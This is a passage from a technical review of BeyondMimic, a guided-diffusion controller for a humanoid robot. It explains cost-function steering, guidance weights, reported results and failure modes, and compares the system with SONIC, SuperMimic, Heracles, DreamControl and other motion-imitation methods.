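| Around the obstacle | 0.10 | 1 | 0.5 | 70% |
| Standing still | 0.30 | 4 | 0 | 17% |

Walking around the obstacle was the least likely of the three movements, but it becomes the most likely because it does fairly well on both costs. For the first row, the calculation is 0.60 × e^{−5} ≈ 0.004, and the last column shows each product as a share of their total.

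The method fails when no likely trajectory satisfies both goals. Suppose the training data contained almost no curved walking, so that the probability of going around the obstacle were 0.0001 instead of 0.10. After guidance, the robot would stand still 57% of the time, walk into the obstacle 42% of the time and go around it only 0.2% of the time. The costs are unchanged, but they can only reweight movements the model can generate.

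Guidance can also miss a route that exists, because it follows a local gradient and does not compare complete options as the table does. If the obstacle is directly in the robot's path, the waypoint cost pulls the robot straight ahead and the barrier cost pushes it straight back. With one body part counted and both costs weighted equally, a target 2 metres away exerts a pull of 3.9, which the barrier matches at a clearance of about 25 centimetres. Neither cost pushes the robot left or right there, so it can stop in front of the obstacle unless the random noise at the start of each cycle tips it to one side.

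BeyondMimic does not choose from a list of named skills in any of these cases. HomeBody, by contrast, connects a vision-language model to a library of separate skills such as navigating, picking up objects and opening drawers. According to Huh and colleagues, the model selects a skill, receives the outcome and revises its next decision if the action failed. With BeyondMimic, if the training data include running and a user commands a speed that people reach only by running, the robot should start to run because the fast trajectories in the data are running trajectories. Without labels, nobody has to define skills, but some requests are harder to express. A cost function must describe a cartwheel, for example, in terms of body positions and speeds.

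### What the user has to set

Guidance strength determines how far the cost can override the model. Consider one predicted speed, and suppose that the model considers 0.6 metres a second most likely, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A joystick cost with weight w and a command g shifts the most likely speed to

(25 × 0.6 + w × g) / (25 + w),

where 25 is 1/0.2², a measure of the model's confidence.

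| Weight w | Command of 1.0 m/s | Command of 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1.72 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.97 |

At a weight of zero, the command has no effect. *APEX* (2024), which steers a pair of robot arms around obstacles, notes that at this limit its model likewise goes back to generating varied but unsafe movements. A weight of 1,000 makes the model follow the slower command almost exactly, at a speed about two standard deviations from its typical one, which is unusual but not extreme. With the faster command, the same weight produces a speed nearly seven standard deviations away. A real walking model's training data probably includes no such speed, so its predictions there would be unreliable. A weight that suits one command can therefore push the robot out of distribution on another.

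A user who combines costs must also put them on comparable scales. The joystick cost is in squared metres per second and the barrier in logarithms of metres, so one unit of each is not necessarily equally important. For example, if a target has only 20 centimetres of clearance from a wall and the costs have equal weights, the waypoint's pull and the wall's push balance when the robot is still about 70 centimetres short of the target, again counting one body part. Reducing the barrier's weight to a tenth brings the robot to within about 26 centimetres, but also weakens the protection against every other obstacle.

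*OneSteer* automates part of this choice. It divides the gradient by its length, so the units of the cost no longer affect the size of the nudge, which is set by a separate strength setting. The nudge also fades as the largest violation, such as the deepest overlap with an obstacle, approaches a small tolerance. A robot that is already clear of the obstacle returns to its normal movement, whereas BeyondMimic's barrier continues to push it. Unlike BeyondMimic at run time, OneSteer's controller also follows a reference motion while it is being steered. If a cost has to move the arms away from that reference, the user must hide the arms' part of it from the component that issues commands, which would otherwise work against the cost.

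Each cost also requires different information. The joystick cost needs only the robot's own velocity. The waypoint cost needs the target's position relative to the robot, and a 10-centimetre error in that position moves the stopping point by the same amount. The obstacle cost needs a distance field for everything the robot might hit. For a moving obstacle, it also needs a forecast of the obstacle's motion, since a person walking at 1 metre a second covers about 30 centimetres within the model's horizon.

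Liao and colleagues took this information from motion capture, so their demonstrations tested the steering but not the robot's ability to perceive a room. *OneSteer* shows that steering and perception can work together, at least for simple shapes. Its G1 built a distance field from its own lidar and passed under a bar 1.1 metres high in four of five attempts.

The model's trajectories contain only the robot's states, so a cost can keep a hand near a box but cannot score where the box will slide when the hand pushes it, unless someone adds a model of the box. This restricts the costs in the preprint to goals about the robot's own movement through a known space.

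### Compared with training for the task

The usual alternative is to train a policy for each task with reinforcement learning. According to an NVIDIA post on its own MaskedMimic system, any change in how a user controlled earlier simulated and real humanoids meant training a new specialised controller. MaskedMimic avoids this for the kinds of control signal included in its training. It should be faster and simpler to run than guidance because it needs no gradients at run time.

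*Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* argues that it can be difficult to collect suitable data and design a training method for goals such as obstacle avoidance. It therefore uses guidance, which can accept new kinds of goals without retraining. BeyondMimic uses guidance on a physical robot for the same reason. A user can add a second obstacle by changing the distance field, or a new type of goal by writing a new cost function.

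Engineers still have to design the cost function, much as they would design a reward. The waypoint cost has two terms, along with a schedule that trades one against the other and a distance that must be treated as a constant when computing the gradient. But a reward for walking to a target also has to discourage falling, shuffling and jerky movement, while the cost can omit these because the model handles them.

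Training has the compensating advantage that the policy experiences the consequences of its actions. A reward need not be differentiable, so it can depend on events such as whether a door latched, and the policy can learn a movement whose benefit comes ten seconds later. *NaP-Control* (2026) makes a related criticism of systems such as UniPhys and Diffuse-CLoC, arguing that calculating gradients during generation makes control slow and sometimes unstable, and that these systems adapt poorly because they do not learn from direct interaction with the environment. NaP-Control keeps a pretrained diffusion policy as a source of natural movement and builds a more efficient method of control on top of it. The speed objection is weaker for BeyondMimic's August tasks, where guided denoising kept up with the physical robot. But BeyondMimic's guided model does not learn from interaction either, so it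 will not improve even if it stumbles on the same kind of step a hundred times.

Harithas, Kwak and colleagues instead use a generative model during training. In *DreamControl-v2*, a diffusion model of human motion guides a policy while it learns to handle objects, helping it find natural movements for long tasks. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to perform them reliably. The method requires a training run for each task, which BeyondMimic's cost functions are meant to avoid.

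## How it performed on unseen tasks and where it failed

A cost function can replace a training run only if the robot it steers does the task reliably. Liao and colleagues measured reliability in simulation for a few tasks and demonstrated others on the physical G1. The November results below come from the research index Frontier, which summarises the rewritten preprint, not the journal article.

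| Task | Version | In simulation | On the physical G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick commands while walking | August | 40 of 50 runs succeeded | Shown, no trial count |
| Walking to a waypoint | August | No figure | Shown, no trial count |
| Avoiding obstacles | August | No figure | Shown, no trial count |
| Walking and running on command | November | Errors of 12.14% and 13.65% | Change from walking to running shown |
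| Cartwheel | November | 95% success | Not in Frontier's list |
| Motion inpainting | November | No figure from Frontier | Not in Frontier's list |

### Joystick and speed commands

The robot failed ten of the 50 runs in the August joystick test, in about ten minutes of steering. Without a cost function steering it, the same model walked for 12.5 minutes in total, with a sudden push every second, and never fell. Steering may therefore make the robot less reliable, but the joystick test also counted a run as a failure if the robot stayed upright and did not follow a command. Liao and colleagues do not report how many of the ten failures were falls.

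BeyondMimic also doesn't specify how closely the robot had to follow a command for a run to count as a success, so a strict judge and a lenient one could reach different success rates from the same 50 runs. This matters most for the turns, because a sidestep can satisfy the joystick cost as well as a turn does.

For the November model, Liao and colleagues report command-tracking errors of 12.14% for walking and 13.65% for running. Frontier gives these as simulation figures, without a formula. They probably measure the difference between the robot's actual velocity and the commanded one. If so, a robot told to walk at 1 metre a second would typically be off by about 12 centimetres a second, and one told to run at 3 metres a second by about 41.

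Errors of this size could have two causes. The robot may have moved consistently slower than commanded, which moderate guidance strength would produce and a user could largely correct by asking for a little more speed. Or its speed may have varied around the right average. Anyone's hips speed up and slow down within each step, and an error calculated at every instant would include this normal variation. The percentages also don't measure how often the robot fell.

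The two figures are close, which suggests that one model follows commands about as well when running as when walking. They do not show the speed at which the robot would fall. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* (2023) describes a simple way to find this limit for another imitation method, MIMOC. A simulated MIT Humanoid started by stepping in place, and the researchers raised the commanded forward speed until it fell. Tracking errors grew once the commanded speed passed 1 metre a second, and the highest speed commanded before the fall was 1.26 metres a second. The same procedure would show how fast a user can drive a robot with BeyondMimic's joystick control before it falls.

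### Waypoints, obstacles and fixed poses

On the physical robot, Liao and colleagues steered the August model by joystick, sent it to waypoints and had it avoid obstacles. These demonstrations show that guided diffusion can work on a real humanoid, but not how often it does, because a video of a success doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

A stronger test would choose perhaps 20 layouts of targets and obstacles in advance and record every fall, every collision and the robot's final distance from the target. Even 20 successes out of 20 would leave some doubt, because a robot with a true success rate of 86% would achieve that about 5% of the time. The final distance would be especially informative for the waypoint task, because the cost function has to slow the robot down as well as move it toward the target.

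There is less evidence for motion inpainting. In the abstract of the November version, Liao and colleagues list it among the tasks that the model solved and then transferred to real hardware. Frontier's list of what ran on the robot includes the 30 tracked clips, a change from walking to running, and obstacle avoidance, but not inpainting. That list may be incomplete, since it also omits the waypoint demonstrations that Frontier mentions a sentence later. But without a result from the robot, inpainting is better treated as a capability shown in simulation. A relevant test would measure the distance between each keyframe and the pose the robot reached at that moment.

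### Switching between skills

The cartwheel may be the most important November result, because the August model had trouble moving between distinct skills. Liao and colleagues report that in simulation the latent model completed a cartwheel in 95% of runs, compared with 5% for a version without the latent encoding. The test helps separate the encoding's effect from that of the wider training data. Frontier doesn't give the number of runs, but even with only 20 for each version, 19 successes against 1 would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

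The comparison is strong evidence that the encoding helps with a fast, difficult movement. Frontier does not describe how the runs began, so the comparison may not also measure switching. The robot had to find its own way into the cartwheel if it was walking normally when the request came, but it only had to finish the movement if it was already taking the preparatory steps. The result also covers a single skill, so the rate for getting from a crawl to a spin kick, for example, could be very different.

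The physical robot switched from walking to running, which is easier because a fast walk and a slow run have similar speeds and postures. People move between them without preparation. The switch still goes beyond the August hardware demonstrations, in which the diffusion model had learned only to walk.

### How new the tasks were

The goals of these tasks were absent from the training. BeyondMimic describes its training as task-agnostic and says that it needs no labelled data, so the network never received a target position, a joystick command or an obstacle.

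The training data probably did contain most of the movements these tasks required. LAFAN1's walking recordings last about three minutes each. At 1 metre a second, a performer covers about 180 metres in that time, far more than the length of a capture studio, so has to turn repeatedly. Curved walking must therefore be common in recordings of this kind, and it is most of what a robot needs to get around an obstacle. Likewise, a person recorded running in a studio has to speed up, slow down and turn. The data also included the cartwheel, along with the dance steps that led into and out of it.

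So although the tasks were absent from training, none of the reported demonstrations clearly required a movement that the recordings lacked. The model produced suitable movements at the right time and place, for purposes that nobody had specified in advance. This is useful because a robot with a wide enough repertoire might rarely need an entirely new movement.

Inpainting could be more demanding, depending on the keyframes. If two poses come from the same recording, half a second apart, the model can succeed by reproducing the performer's movement between them. Connecting poses from different recordings is harder because the movement between them may not be in the data.

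The results also don't show how the model produces movements that no single recording contains. It may interpolate between similar examples, such as producing a walk at 1.1 metres a second after training on walks at 1.0 and 1.2. Or it may recombine, joining parts of different recordings in an order that none of them shows. Recombination matters more for general-purpose control because it can produce a very large number of sequences from a modest number of skills. With interpolation alone, the training data would have to include an example close to every behaviour the robot might need.

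Researchers could check whether the model replays its training recordings or recombines them, without training anything new. They could cut the robot's executed movement into short windows, align each one for position and heading, and search the training data for the nearest match. If one recording matches a whole turn, the model has more or less replayed it. If consecutive windows match different recordings, and no recording contains the join, the model has recombined them. To decide how close a match has to be, the researchers could measure how far a new recording of an ordinary walk typically lies from the existing ones.

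Retraining the model with part of the data removed would be a more decisive test. Researchers could keep the steady walking and steady running, delete every transition between them, and then command the retrained model to speed up from a walk to a run. Success would show that it can produce a transition absent from its training data. To test interpolation, they could instead delete all walking between 0.9 and 1.1 metres per second and command a speed of 1.0.

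The transition from walking to running would have to be deleted after the trackers have run in simulation, because BeyondMimic's training data come from robots whose physics the software varies, and a disturbed robot might stumble from a walk into a few running steps. Training a third model with an equal amount of data removed at random would show whether a drop in performance came from the missing transition or from having less data.

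A simpler form of this evidence already exists for MIMOC. *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots* reports that the simulated MIT Humanoid could walk in all directions, separately and in combination, although the reference movements did not include this. Walking diagonally is a small extension compared with joining a walk to a cartwheel, but the researchers knew what their references contained, so they could state exactly what was new.

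### What motion capture supplied

Frontier reports that motion capture located the targets and obstacles for the November version, as it had in the August demonstrations. Neither set of tests therefore covered perception, which would add several sources of error. A robot's own sensors cannot detect a box hidden behind a table, and their measurements are delayed and noisy. The robot also sways and turns as it walks, and any error in its estimated heading shifts every object on its map. If the heading is wrong by 5 degrees, an obstacle 3 metres away appears about 26 centimetres from its true position, which could use up the clearance the cost function was meant to preserve.

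Motion capture also gave the diffusion model a better estimate of the robot's own state, which may have helped even in the joystick demonstrations, where the robot needs no information about the room. If the robot walks at the commanded 1.0 metre a second but its estimator reports 0.9, guidance will speed it up until the estimate matches the command, so the true speed ends up too high. Motion capture prevents most of this error because its cameras measure the body directly.

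The first-stage trackers transferred well to the physical robot without cameras, but this is not evidence that the steered model would also work without them.

### Errors in the robot's estimate of itself

According to Frontier, Liao and colleagues list five ways the system fails in the November version. The August preprint separately describes state-estimation failures and difficulty switching from one skill to another, which resembles the last item on the list. As far as the reported results show, neither version gives a frequency for any of the five failures.

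The first problem is that errors in the estimated state carry over into the generated motion. Liao and colleagues had already seen occasional failures of this kind in August, when unexpected contacts caused estimation errors during some of the diffusion policy's recoveries. Such contacts also caused estimation errors when the trackers got up from the floor.

A false speed estimate can cause more trouble for the diffusion model than for a tracking policy, which always has a recording to return to. The diffusion model generates its next motion from a recent history that includes the estimated speeds. If the estimator falsely detects the robot sliding left at 0.3 metres a second, that history resembles the start of a stumble. The model may then generate an unnecessary recovery step, which changes the contacts again and can make the next estimate worse.

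*SCDP* (Carroll, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid the estimator. Its diffusion policy for humanoid walking receives only a history of readings from the robot's own sensors, but during training it has to predict the complete future states and actions, which the simulator provides exactly. To do this well, the network has to learn to infer the robot's motion from incomplete readings. Because the predicted trajectory includes states, a cost function could in principle still steer such a model.

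This would remove the need for motion capture to measure the robot's speed, which the robot can infer from its joints and inertial sensors. But those sensors can't detect where a waypoint is. Small errors in speed also add up to a growing error in position, so a long walk to a fixed point would still require cameras, lidar or some other way of recognising the surroundings.

### A view of less than a metre

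The November model predicts 0.64 seconds ahead, which Liao and colleagues acknowledge is too short for long-horizon planning. A robot moving at a brisk walking pace of 1.5 metres a second would cover 0.96 metres in that time. The August preprint gives its horizon as 16 steps but doesn't state the step rate. Those steps would last 0.64 seconds at 25 steps a second, or 0.32 seconds at 50, so the later model may not predict any further ahead.

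The limitation would show if a robot stood close to the middle of a wall 4 metres wide, with its target 3 metres ahead on the other side. It would first have to walk 2 metres sideways, which takes 2 seconds at 1 metre a second. Within the model's horizon it can cover only 64 centimetres of this, and by then the target is 3.07 metres away instead of 3. Every trajectory that begins the detour therefore has a slightly worse waypoint cost than standing still. The detour's advantage appears only after the robot has passed the end of the wall, well beyond the model's horizon.

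A conventional path planner could solve this by finding a route on a map and placing waypoints along it, including one at the end of the wall. The diffusion model would only have to reach the next waypoint. This approach is less risky than the planner-and-controller systems that BeyondMimic was designed to replace, because the planner would supply locations rather than whole-body poses that the robot might be unable to reach. The approach does not help with movements that need long preparation, such as a run-up before a jump over a gap.

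A longer horizon is the more direct remedy. *UniPhys* predicts only 8 steps when text controls its simulated characters but 28 for tasks that use a cost function, so a longer horizon was evidently worthwhile there. But a horizon long enough for the detour above would at least triple the amount BeyondMimic must denoise in each cycle, and predictions several seconds ahead become unreliable whenever a foot slips.

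Diffuse-CLoC, BeyondMimic's predecessor in simulation, had broader aims. The RAI Institute describes it as a model for various unseen, long-horizon tasks. In most of BeyondMimic's tasks on the physical robot, moving well for the next half-second also brought the robot closer to its goal.

### Starts, stops and fine movements

The tendency to stumble at the start and end of motions limits the robot's practical use, since a working robot spends much of its day starting and stopping. Recordings usually begin and end wherever an editor cut them, which may be halfway through a step. When a recording in the distilled model's training data ends mid-step, it doesn't include the motion that follows, from which the network could learn how to come to rest.

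Adding a short transition at each end of the recorded movement, so that the robot starts from a stable stance and returns to one, might reduce the problem. The trackers would practise these transitions, and their recorded behaviour would give the diffusion model examples of starting and stopping. This takes little work, although an artificial transition may look less natural than the recording it joins.

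Guidance also works better for coarse objectives than for fine ones. A robot that walks 12% too slowly still reaches its destination, and one that passes an obstacle at 40 centimetres instead of 50 still avoids it. Placing a hand takes more precision. If the model would naturally place a hand 20 centimetres from a door handle and guidance closes 88% of that distance, the hand stops 2.4 centimetres short. That error wouldn't matter for a wave, but it would prevent the robot from gripping the handle.

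Giving the task objective more weight would close more of the distance but could push the robot out of distribution. A separate arm controller could make the last small correction after the diffusion model positions the body. That controller would have to account for balance, because reaching forward shifts the robot's weight, and it would again be a component designed for one kind of task.

### Repeating one pattern

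The last listed failure is that the model can get stuck repeating a motion pattern. The 95% success rate on the cartwheel suggests that the latent encoding considerably reduced the August model's difficulty with transitions, but the November list suggests that some difficulty remained. The "seamless task switching" in the November abstract therefore describes the model's best performance.

A model that continues its own recent movement can easily get stuck repeating it. After a step with the left foot and a step with the right, the most likely continuation is another step with the left. A tracking policy eventually moves on because it follows a recording that does. The August model's history covered only four time steps, too few to tell whether the robot had performed a dance move once or ten times, so it had no reason to treat another repetition as less likely after ten than after one.

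A cost function can stop the robot from repeating a movement if that movement scores badly. For example, if the robot marches on the spot in front of a waypoint, the waypoint cost steers it forward. But for a request such as "finish the dance", a user would have to express progress as positions and speeds. Giving the model a longer history might help, as might an input showing how far through a skill the robot is. That input would require labels on the recordings, which the system currently doesn't need.

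### When the robot falls or meets a barrier

Liao and colleagues observed in August that some failures were milder than they had expected. When the robot fell, or when the gantry that holds it during tests blocked its way, the diffusion model tended to keep it mostly still. An operator could then safely lift the robot back into a normal position, where it resumed control. They said typical policies trained by reinforcement learning often move erratically in such situations, and suggested that the milder behaviour could be highly beneficial where people work near robots.

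This is a laboratory observation, not a measured result. The preprint reports no joint speeds, motor torques or fall counts, and no trial in which a diffusion model and a reinforcement-learned policy started from the same fallen pose. But the researchers handled the robot regularly, so they probably had a good sense of which controller was more dangerous to approach.

One possible explanation is the history that the model receives. A robot held by a gantry has hardly moved for several steps, and in recordings of people, someone who has hardly moved usually stays still a moment longer, so the most plausible continuation is little movement. A tracking policy, however, follows a recording that keeps advancing while the robot lies on the floor. The tracking error grows, and the policy may respond with larger and larger corrections. If this explanation is right, the difference between the model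 and the tracking policy comes as much from following a recording as from reinforcement learning.

The explanation also suggests that the calm behaviour might not appear when a robot trips while running. The robot would enter an unfamiliar state while moving fast, so its history would contain no stillness to continue. Stopping would also be unsafe, since a robot that stops moving halfway through a step will fall. The same preprint reports failures when the diffusion policy was trying to recover, so the model does not always become still when something goes wrong.

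A robot working near people would need a more dependable safeguard. *RAPT* (2026) describes a monitor that runs 50 times a second alongside a humanoid's control policy and detects when the robot has left the conditions it learned in. The monitor learns normal operation from large-scale simulation. It is meant for policies that seem robust in simulation but enter unfamiliar states with high confidence on the real robot, where the resulting failures can go unnoticed and damage the hardware. Such a monitor could cut the motor power or call an operator when BeyondMimic's robot falls, whether or not the diffusion model keeps it still.

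## Other ways to get new behaviour from imitated motion

BeyondMimic produces new behaviour by steering a generative model while the robot moves. Other groups also start from human recordings and policies that track them, but use the generative model differently. Some use it to generate motions for one large tracking policy to follow. Others use it only during training, to give a reinforcement learning policy examples of sensible movement. These choices determine what a user can later ask the robot to do without more training.

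### One tracker, many sources of motion

NVIDIA's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relies on a single large tracker. It adapted BeyondMimic's training environment but trained one policy on 611 hours of human motion, about 240 times BeyondMimic's 2.5 hours. The policy has 42 million parameters and took seven days to train on 128 GPUs. *SONIC* appeared as a preprint in November 2025 and in *Science Robotics* in 2026, in the same issue as BeyondMimic.

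This tracker still needs a motion to follow, and a separate planner can supply one. The planner receives the robot's recent poses and a target pose 0.8 to 2.4 seconds away, and generates the movement between them. The software turns a joystick command into a target position and heading, and takes the target pose from a recorded clip in the chosen style, such as stealthy or injured walking. One clip per style is enough, and the planner covers more than 25 skills and styles, including crawling and boxing. SONIC's planner is trained directly to fill in motion this way, while BeyondMimic uses guidance to perform the same kind of task, called motion inpainting, without training on it.

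Motion can also come from GEM, a model that converts live video, text prompts or music into human movement. SONIC has three encoders, one for robot motion, one for human motion, and one for head and hand positions combined with robot leg motion. All three output the same kind of code, which a shared decoder uses with sensor readings to produce motor commands. An operator can therefore switch from video to text to music while the same policy keeps running.

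All these interfaces take a description of a movement. A cost function can instead describe a condition, such as keeping every part of the body at least 20 centimetres from a table. BeyondMimic can use the formula for this distance directly in a cost function. SONIC's planner has no input for such a condition, so a person or another program would have to find a suitable path and send it as commands or target poses.

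SONIC needs further training to handle objects by itself. Luo and colleagues teleoperated the robot to collect between 200 and 3,900 demonstrations per task, then trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into actions, to control the robot through SONIC's codes. The model succeeded in 60% to 95% of trials, depending on the task and object, with 10 to 20 trials each. On three of the tasks, they also trained a version that generated explicit body poses, and its success rate averaged 27%, compared with 68% for the version that generated codes. This supports the idea behind BeyondMimic's latent encoding, since small errors in a compact code seem to matter less than small errors in a full description of the body.

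### What the extra data and computing bought

Luo and colleagues compared SONIC with BeyondMimic's tracker, which they retrained on many LAFAN1 motions at once using the public code. On kinds of motion absent from SONIC's training, SONIC completed 98.5% of clips in simulation and BeyondMimic's tracker completed 82.0%. On PHUMA, an outside collection, the completion rates were 97.2% for SONIC and 73.8% for BeyondMimic's tracker.

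Most of this gap may come from the data, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. BeyondMimic's tracker learned from far fewer recordings, and its designers trained a separate policy for each one. Network size seems to explain much less. In a separate test on unfamiliar motions, SONIC's smallest network, with 1.2 million parameters, completed 98.0% of them, and its largest completed 99.6%.

The large tracker also transferred well to hardware, completing 123 of 124 motions on a physical G1 with one attempt at each. The robot's feet tracked less accurately than the rest of its body. They were 5.4 centimetres from their targets on average, compared with 2.9 centimetres in simulation. That error is probably small enough for a dance but could matter on a narrow step.

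SONIC also fell less often than OpenHomie, a controller designed to walk at a commanded speed while an operator controls the arms. At commanded speeds of up to 5 metres a second, SONIC stayed upright in 197 of 200 simulated runs and OpenHomie in 86. OpenHomie failed mainly above 2 metres a second. The system with the smaller speed error differed between slow and fast commands, which suggests that OpenHomie was more accurate when walking slowly.

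### Training a large tracker for less

Few university laboratories can use 128 GPUs for a week. Laboratories can download NVIDIA's released model, *GEAR-SONIC*, but changing the robot or the training method still requires new training. *SONIC-K1* (2026) describes one such change, a port to a small humanoid from Booster Robotics using a single GPU.

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026), led by BeyondMimic's first author, aims to make training more efficient. It keeps BeyondMimic's tracking reward, with a few changes, but replaces the usual way of improving the policy. Standard reinforcement learning favours actions that earned more reward, but it does not calculate how changing one action would have affected the result.

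SuperMimic trains a second network, called a world model, to predict what the simulator will do next. The current policy collects experience in the simulator, and the world model learns from eight-step windows of that experience. The policy then practises inside the world model for 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. Because the world model is a neural network, the software can trace a loss of reward back through every predicted step to calculate how each earlier action should change. A critic estimates the reward that would follow those 0.64 seconds. The cycle then repeats with the improved policy.

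This saves effort because every recording uses the same body. The world model learns the same masses, motors and contacts from a tennis swing as from a cartwheel. Its prediction error stayed roughly constant as the library grew from 1 to 264 hours of motion.

After three hours of training on one NVIDIA H100 GPU, SuperMimic beat the tracking score of SONIC's released model. It failed on 25 of 129,514 motions, compared with 179 for SONIC. After 9.8 hours on two GPUs, it failed on none. SONIC's training used about 7,200 times as many GPU-hours as SuperMimic's three-hour run.

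However, both systems had trained on the motions in the benchmark, so it measures how completely each tracker learned its library, while SONIC's 98.5% measures performance on unfamiliar motions. The test also uses SuperMimic's own definition of failure. More than two thirds of SONIC's failures were in seven small groups of difficult motions, including all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls, and it failed on only 50 of the other 129,287 motions. Liao, Shao and colleagues had removed clips that involved stairs, boxes, chairs and similar objects, so the result applies only to flat, empty ground.

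The GPUs also differ. An H100 has up to 5.5 times the peak speed of SONIC's L40s for some calculations, but is slower for others. SONIC also trained on about 2.3 times as much motion, and trained encoders for human and mixed input as well as robot motion. These differences fall far short of explaining a factor of 7,200, but the exact ratio reflects them as well as the algorithm.

A test on LAFAN1 is better evidence for the method than the comparison with SONIC because it was more controlled, with the same motions, reward and policy size for both methods. Liao, Shao and colleagues reached a score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect tracking, in 1.2 hours on one GPU. Standard reinforcement learning reached 0.60 on one GPU after 18 hours, and 0.72 on eight.

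Training time has continued to fall. *XMimic and XSoma* (November 2026) trains one policy on all 40 LAFAN1 recordings in under a minute, excluding start-up and compilation. Its fastest setup uses four H100s. BeyondMimic could also benefit, because its distillation doesn't seem to require a separate tracker for each recording.

SuperMimic's preliminary work on speed commands also bears on BeyondMimic's guidance. Liao, Shao and colleagues trained two ways of following a commanded velocity. One learned to reproduce the recorded movement that had the commanded velocity, and the other received a reward for matching the velocity itself. Over 672 commands, the typical error was 49% for the version that copied recordings and 16% for the version with its own reward. The copying version also fell in every trial on seven fast turns, for which the library contained almost no examples. Guided diffusion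 is a different method, but it relies on recorded behaviour too, and its model never practises a command that the recordings lack. (Each version had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

### When the tracker cannot follow

BeyondMimic generates states and actions together to avoid the gap between planning and control. Systems with a separate tracker need another way to handle generated movements that the robot cannot perform.

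To make its tracker more tolerant, SONIC randomly disturbs the motions that the tracker has to follow during training. At run time, it softens abrupt commands with a formula that behaves like a damped spring before they reach the planner. If a standing robot is told to move at 2 metres a second, the formula places the next target about 1 metre ahead after one second, instead of 2. The robot may still lose its balance in very dynamic motions or extreme conditions.

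*Heracles* (X-Humanoid Heracles Project Team, 2026) rewrites the reference motion when the robot strays from it. A generative model between the reference and the tracker takes the robot's current state and the pose it should be in, then generates the next 0.2 seconds of movement. The model learned by taking two moments from the same recording and generating the start of the movement that connects them. Its output is almost the original motion when the robot is close to the reference. If the robot is on the floor and the reference is standing, the situation resembles the start of a getting-up recording, so the model generates the first part of getting up. It replans 25 times a second until the robot rejoins the reference.

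The following simulation results give the share of the reference motion during which the robot's height and tilt stayed within set limits. The main test used 101 unseen motions.

| System | All test motions | Falling and getting up |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network with BeyondMimic-style inputs | 84.8% | 44.0% |
| SONIC, reproduced | 79.3% | 42.8% |
| Heracles, tracker only | 87.2% | 48.2% |
| Heracles with its generator | 90.6% | 90.0% |

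The generator made a large difference to getting up and a small one elsewhere. It also increased the error in joint angles by about 12% over all the motions, so some of the recovery came from giving up precision. SONIC's low score is weak evidence about the model trained on 128 GPUs, because the reproduction had the same training budget as the other systems. Some test motions also consisted of fixed poses with sudden jumps between them, which favours a system that generates its own transitions.

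The gain depended on adding noise to the generator's training states. Without it, completion over all the motions fell to 78.6%, below the 87.2% the tracker achieved without a generator. A real or simulated robot never matches a recording exactly, and a generator trained only on clean states can apparently misdirect the tracker.

### Adapting to terrain

Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, keep the generator fixed and train the tracker to compensate for the generator's errors. Their G1 crosses boxes, hurdles and stairs using onboard lidar and computers, whereas BeyondMimic's obstacle demonstrations relied on motion capture.

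The dataset began with about five minutes of motion, including climbing onto a 50-centimetre box and vaulting over a 35-centimetre hurdle. Changing the obstacles and adjusting the movements to fit expanded it to about an hour. A tracking policy then performed the adjusted movements in simulation, and its recorded motion became the training data. This step removed poses and timings that the robot could not achieve.

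A diffusion model then learned to generate half a second of movement from a direction, a map of nearby ground heights and the last two frames of motion. The tracker also receives the height map. In a final stage, the tracker practised with the diffusion model on more varied terrain. It was rewarded both for following the generated motion and for heading in the commanded direction, so it could learn when to depart from a bad reference. The physical robot sometimes walked around a box it was badly placed to climb, even though the diffusion model had generated a climbing motion.

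Zhang and colleagues tested the same tracker with a fixed reference motion and with newly generated ones, using 500 simulated robots for each condition. The comparison is clearest on the tallest obstacles.

| Obstacle | Tallest in the motion data | Height tested | Fixed reference | Generated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 75 cm | 80 cm | 23.0% | 96.2% |
| Hurdle | 45 cm | 55 cm | 34.8% | 92.0% |
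| Stairs | 20 cm per step | 25 cm per step | 11.4% | 98.6% |

The fixed references came from lower obstacles, so they provided the wrong movement, and generating a new reference largely solved the problem. All three heights exceed those in the motion data but fall within the range the tracker practised in the final stage, so reinforcement learning helped the system go somewhat beyond its recordings. The physical robot climbed a 75-centimetre box and crossed a mixed course, but Zhang and colleagues do not report hardware success rates.

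The user can choose only a direction. A new type of obstacle would probably need new motion data and another round of practice. The system performs worse when the lidar map is poor.

Other groups divide the work differently. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve the generator, so that it produces movements better suited to the ground. *PGMT* (2026) pairs motions and terrain at random during training and lets its tracker depart from the reference where the ground requires it. PGMT handled obstacles up to 37 centimetres high on a physical G1.

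### Using generated motion only for training

The generator can help train a policy without running on the robot. *T-GMP* (2026), for example, uses motion generated for the local terrain to teach a walking policy natural movement. DreamControl applies a similar idea to handling objects, where reinforcement learning has trouble discovering long, coordinated movements by chance.

To teach a robot to pick up a bottle, *DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas and colleagues, 2025) first uses a diffusion model of human motion to generate the movement of someone picking up a bottle, with the wrist at a given place at a given time. It fits the resulting 9.8 seconds of movement to the G1 and discards examples that look infeasible. In simulation, it then places a bottle where the hand will be at that time. The policy earns reward for staying close to the generated movement and for completing the task. On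 the physical robot, the policy no longer needs the generated movement.

An imperfect reference motion matters less in DreamControl because the policy can follow it less closely to complete the task. BeyondMimic's guidance has to work in real time, while DreamControl can take hours to turn a rough movement into a reliable one.

The original pipeline needed manual work because the diffusion model positioned a human wrist correctly, but the wrist moved when the software fitted the motion to the smaller robot. Users had to guess which position to request so that the robot's wrist would end up in the right place. In the successor, Harithas and colleagues fit the recordings to the G1 first and train the diffusion model on robot motion, so users can specify the robot's wrist position directly. In their tests, 68% of the generated movements passed an automatic filter, compared with 4% to 8% when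 they searched for human wrist positions that would still be correct after conversion.

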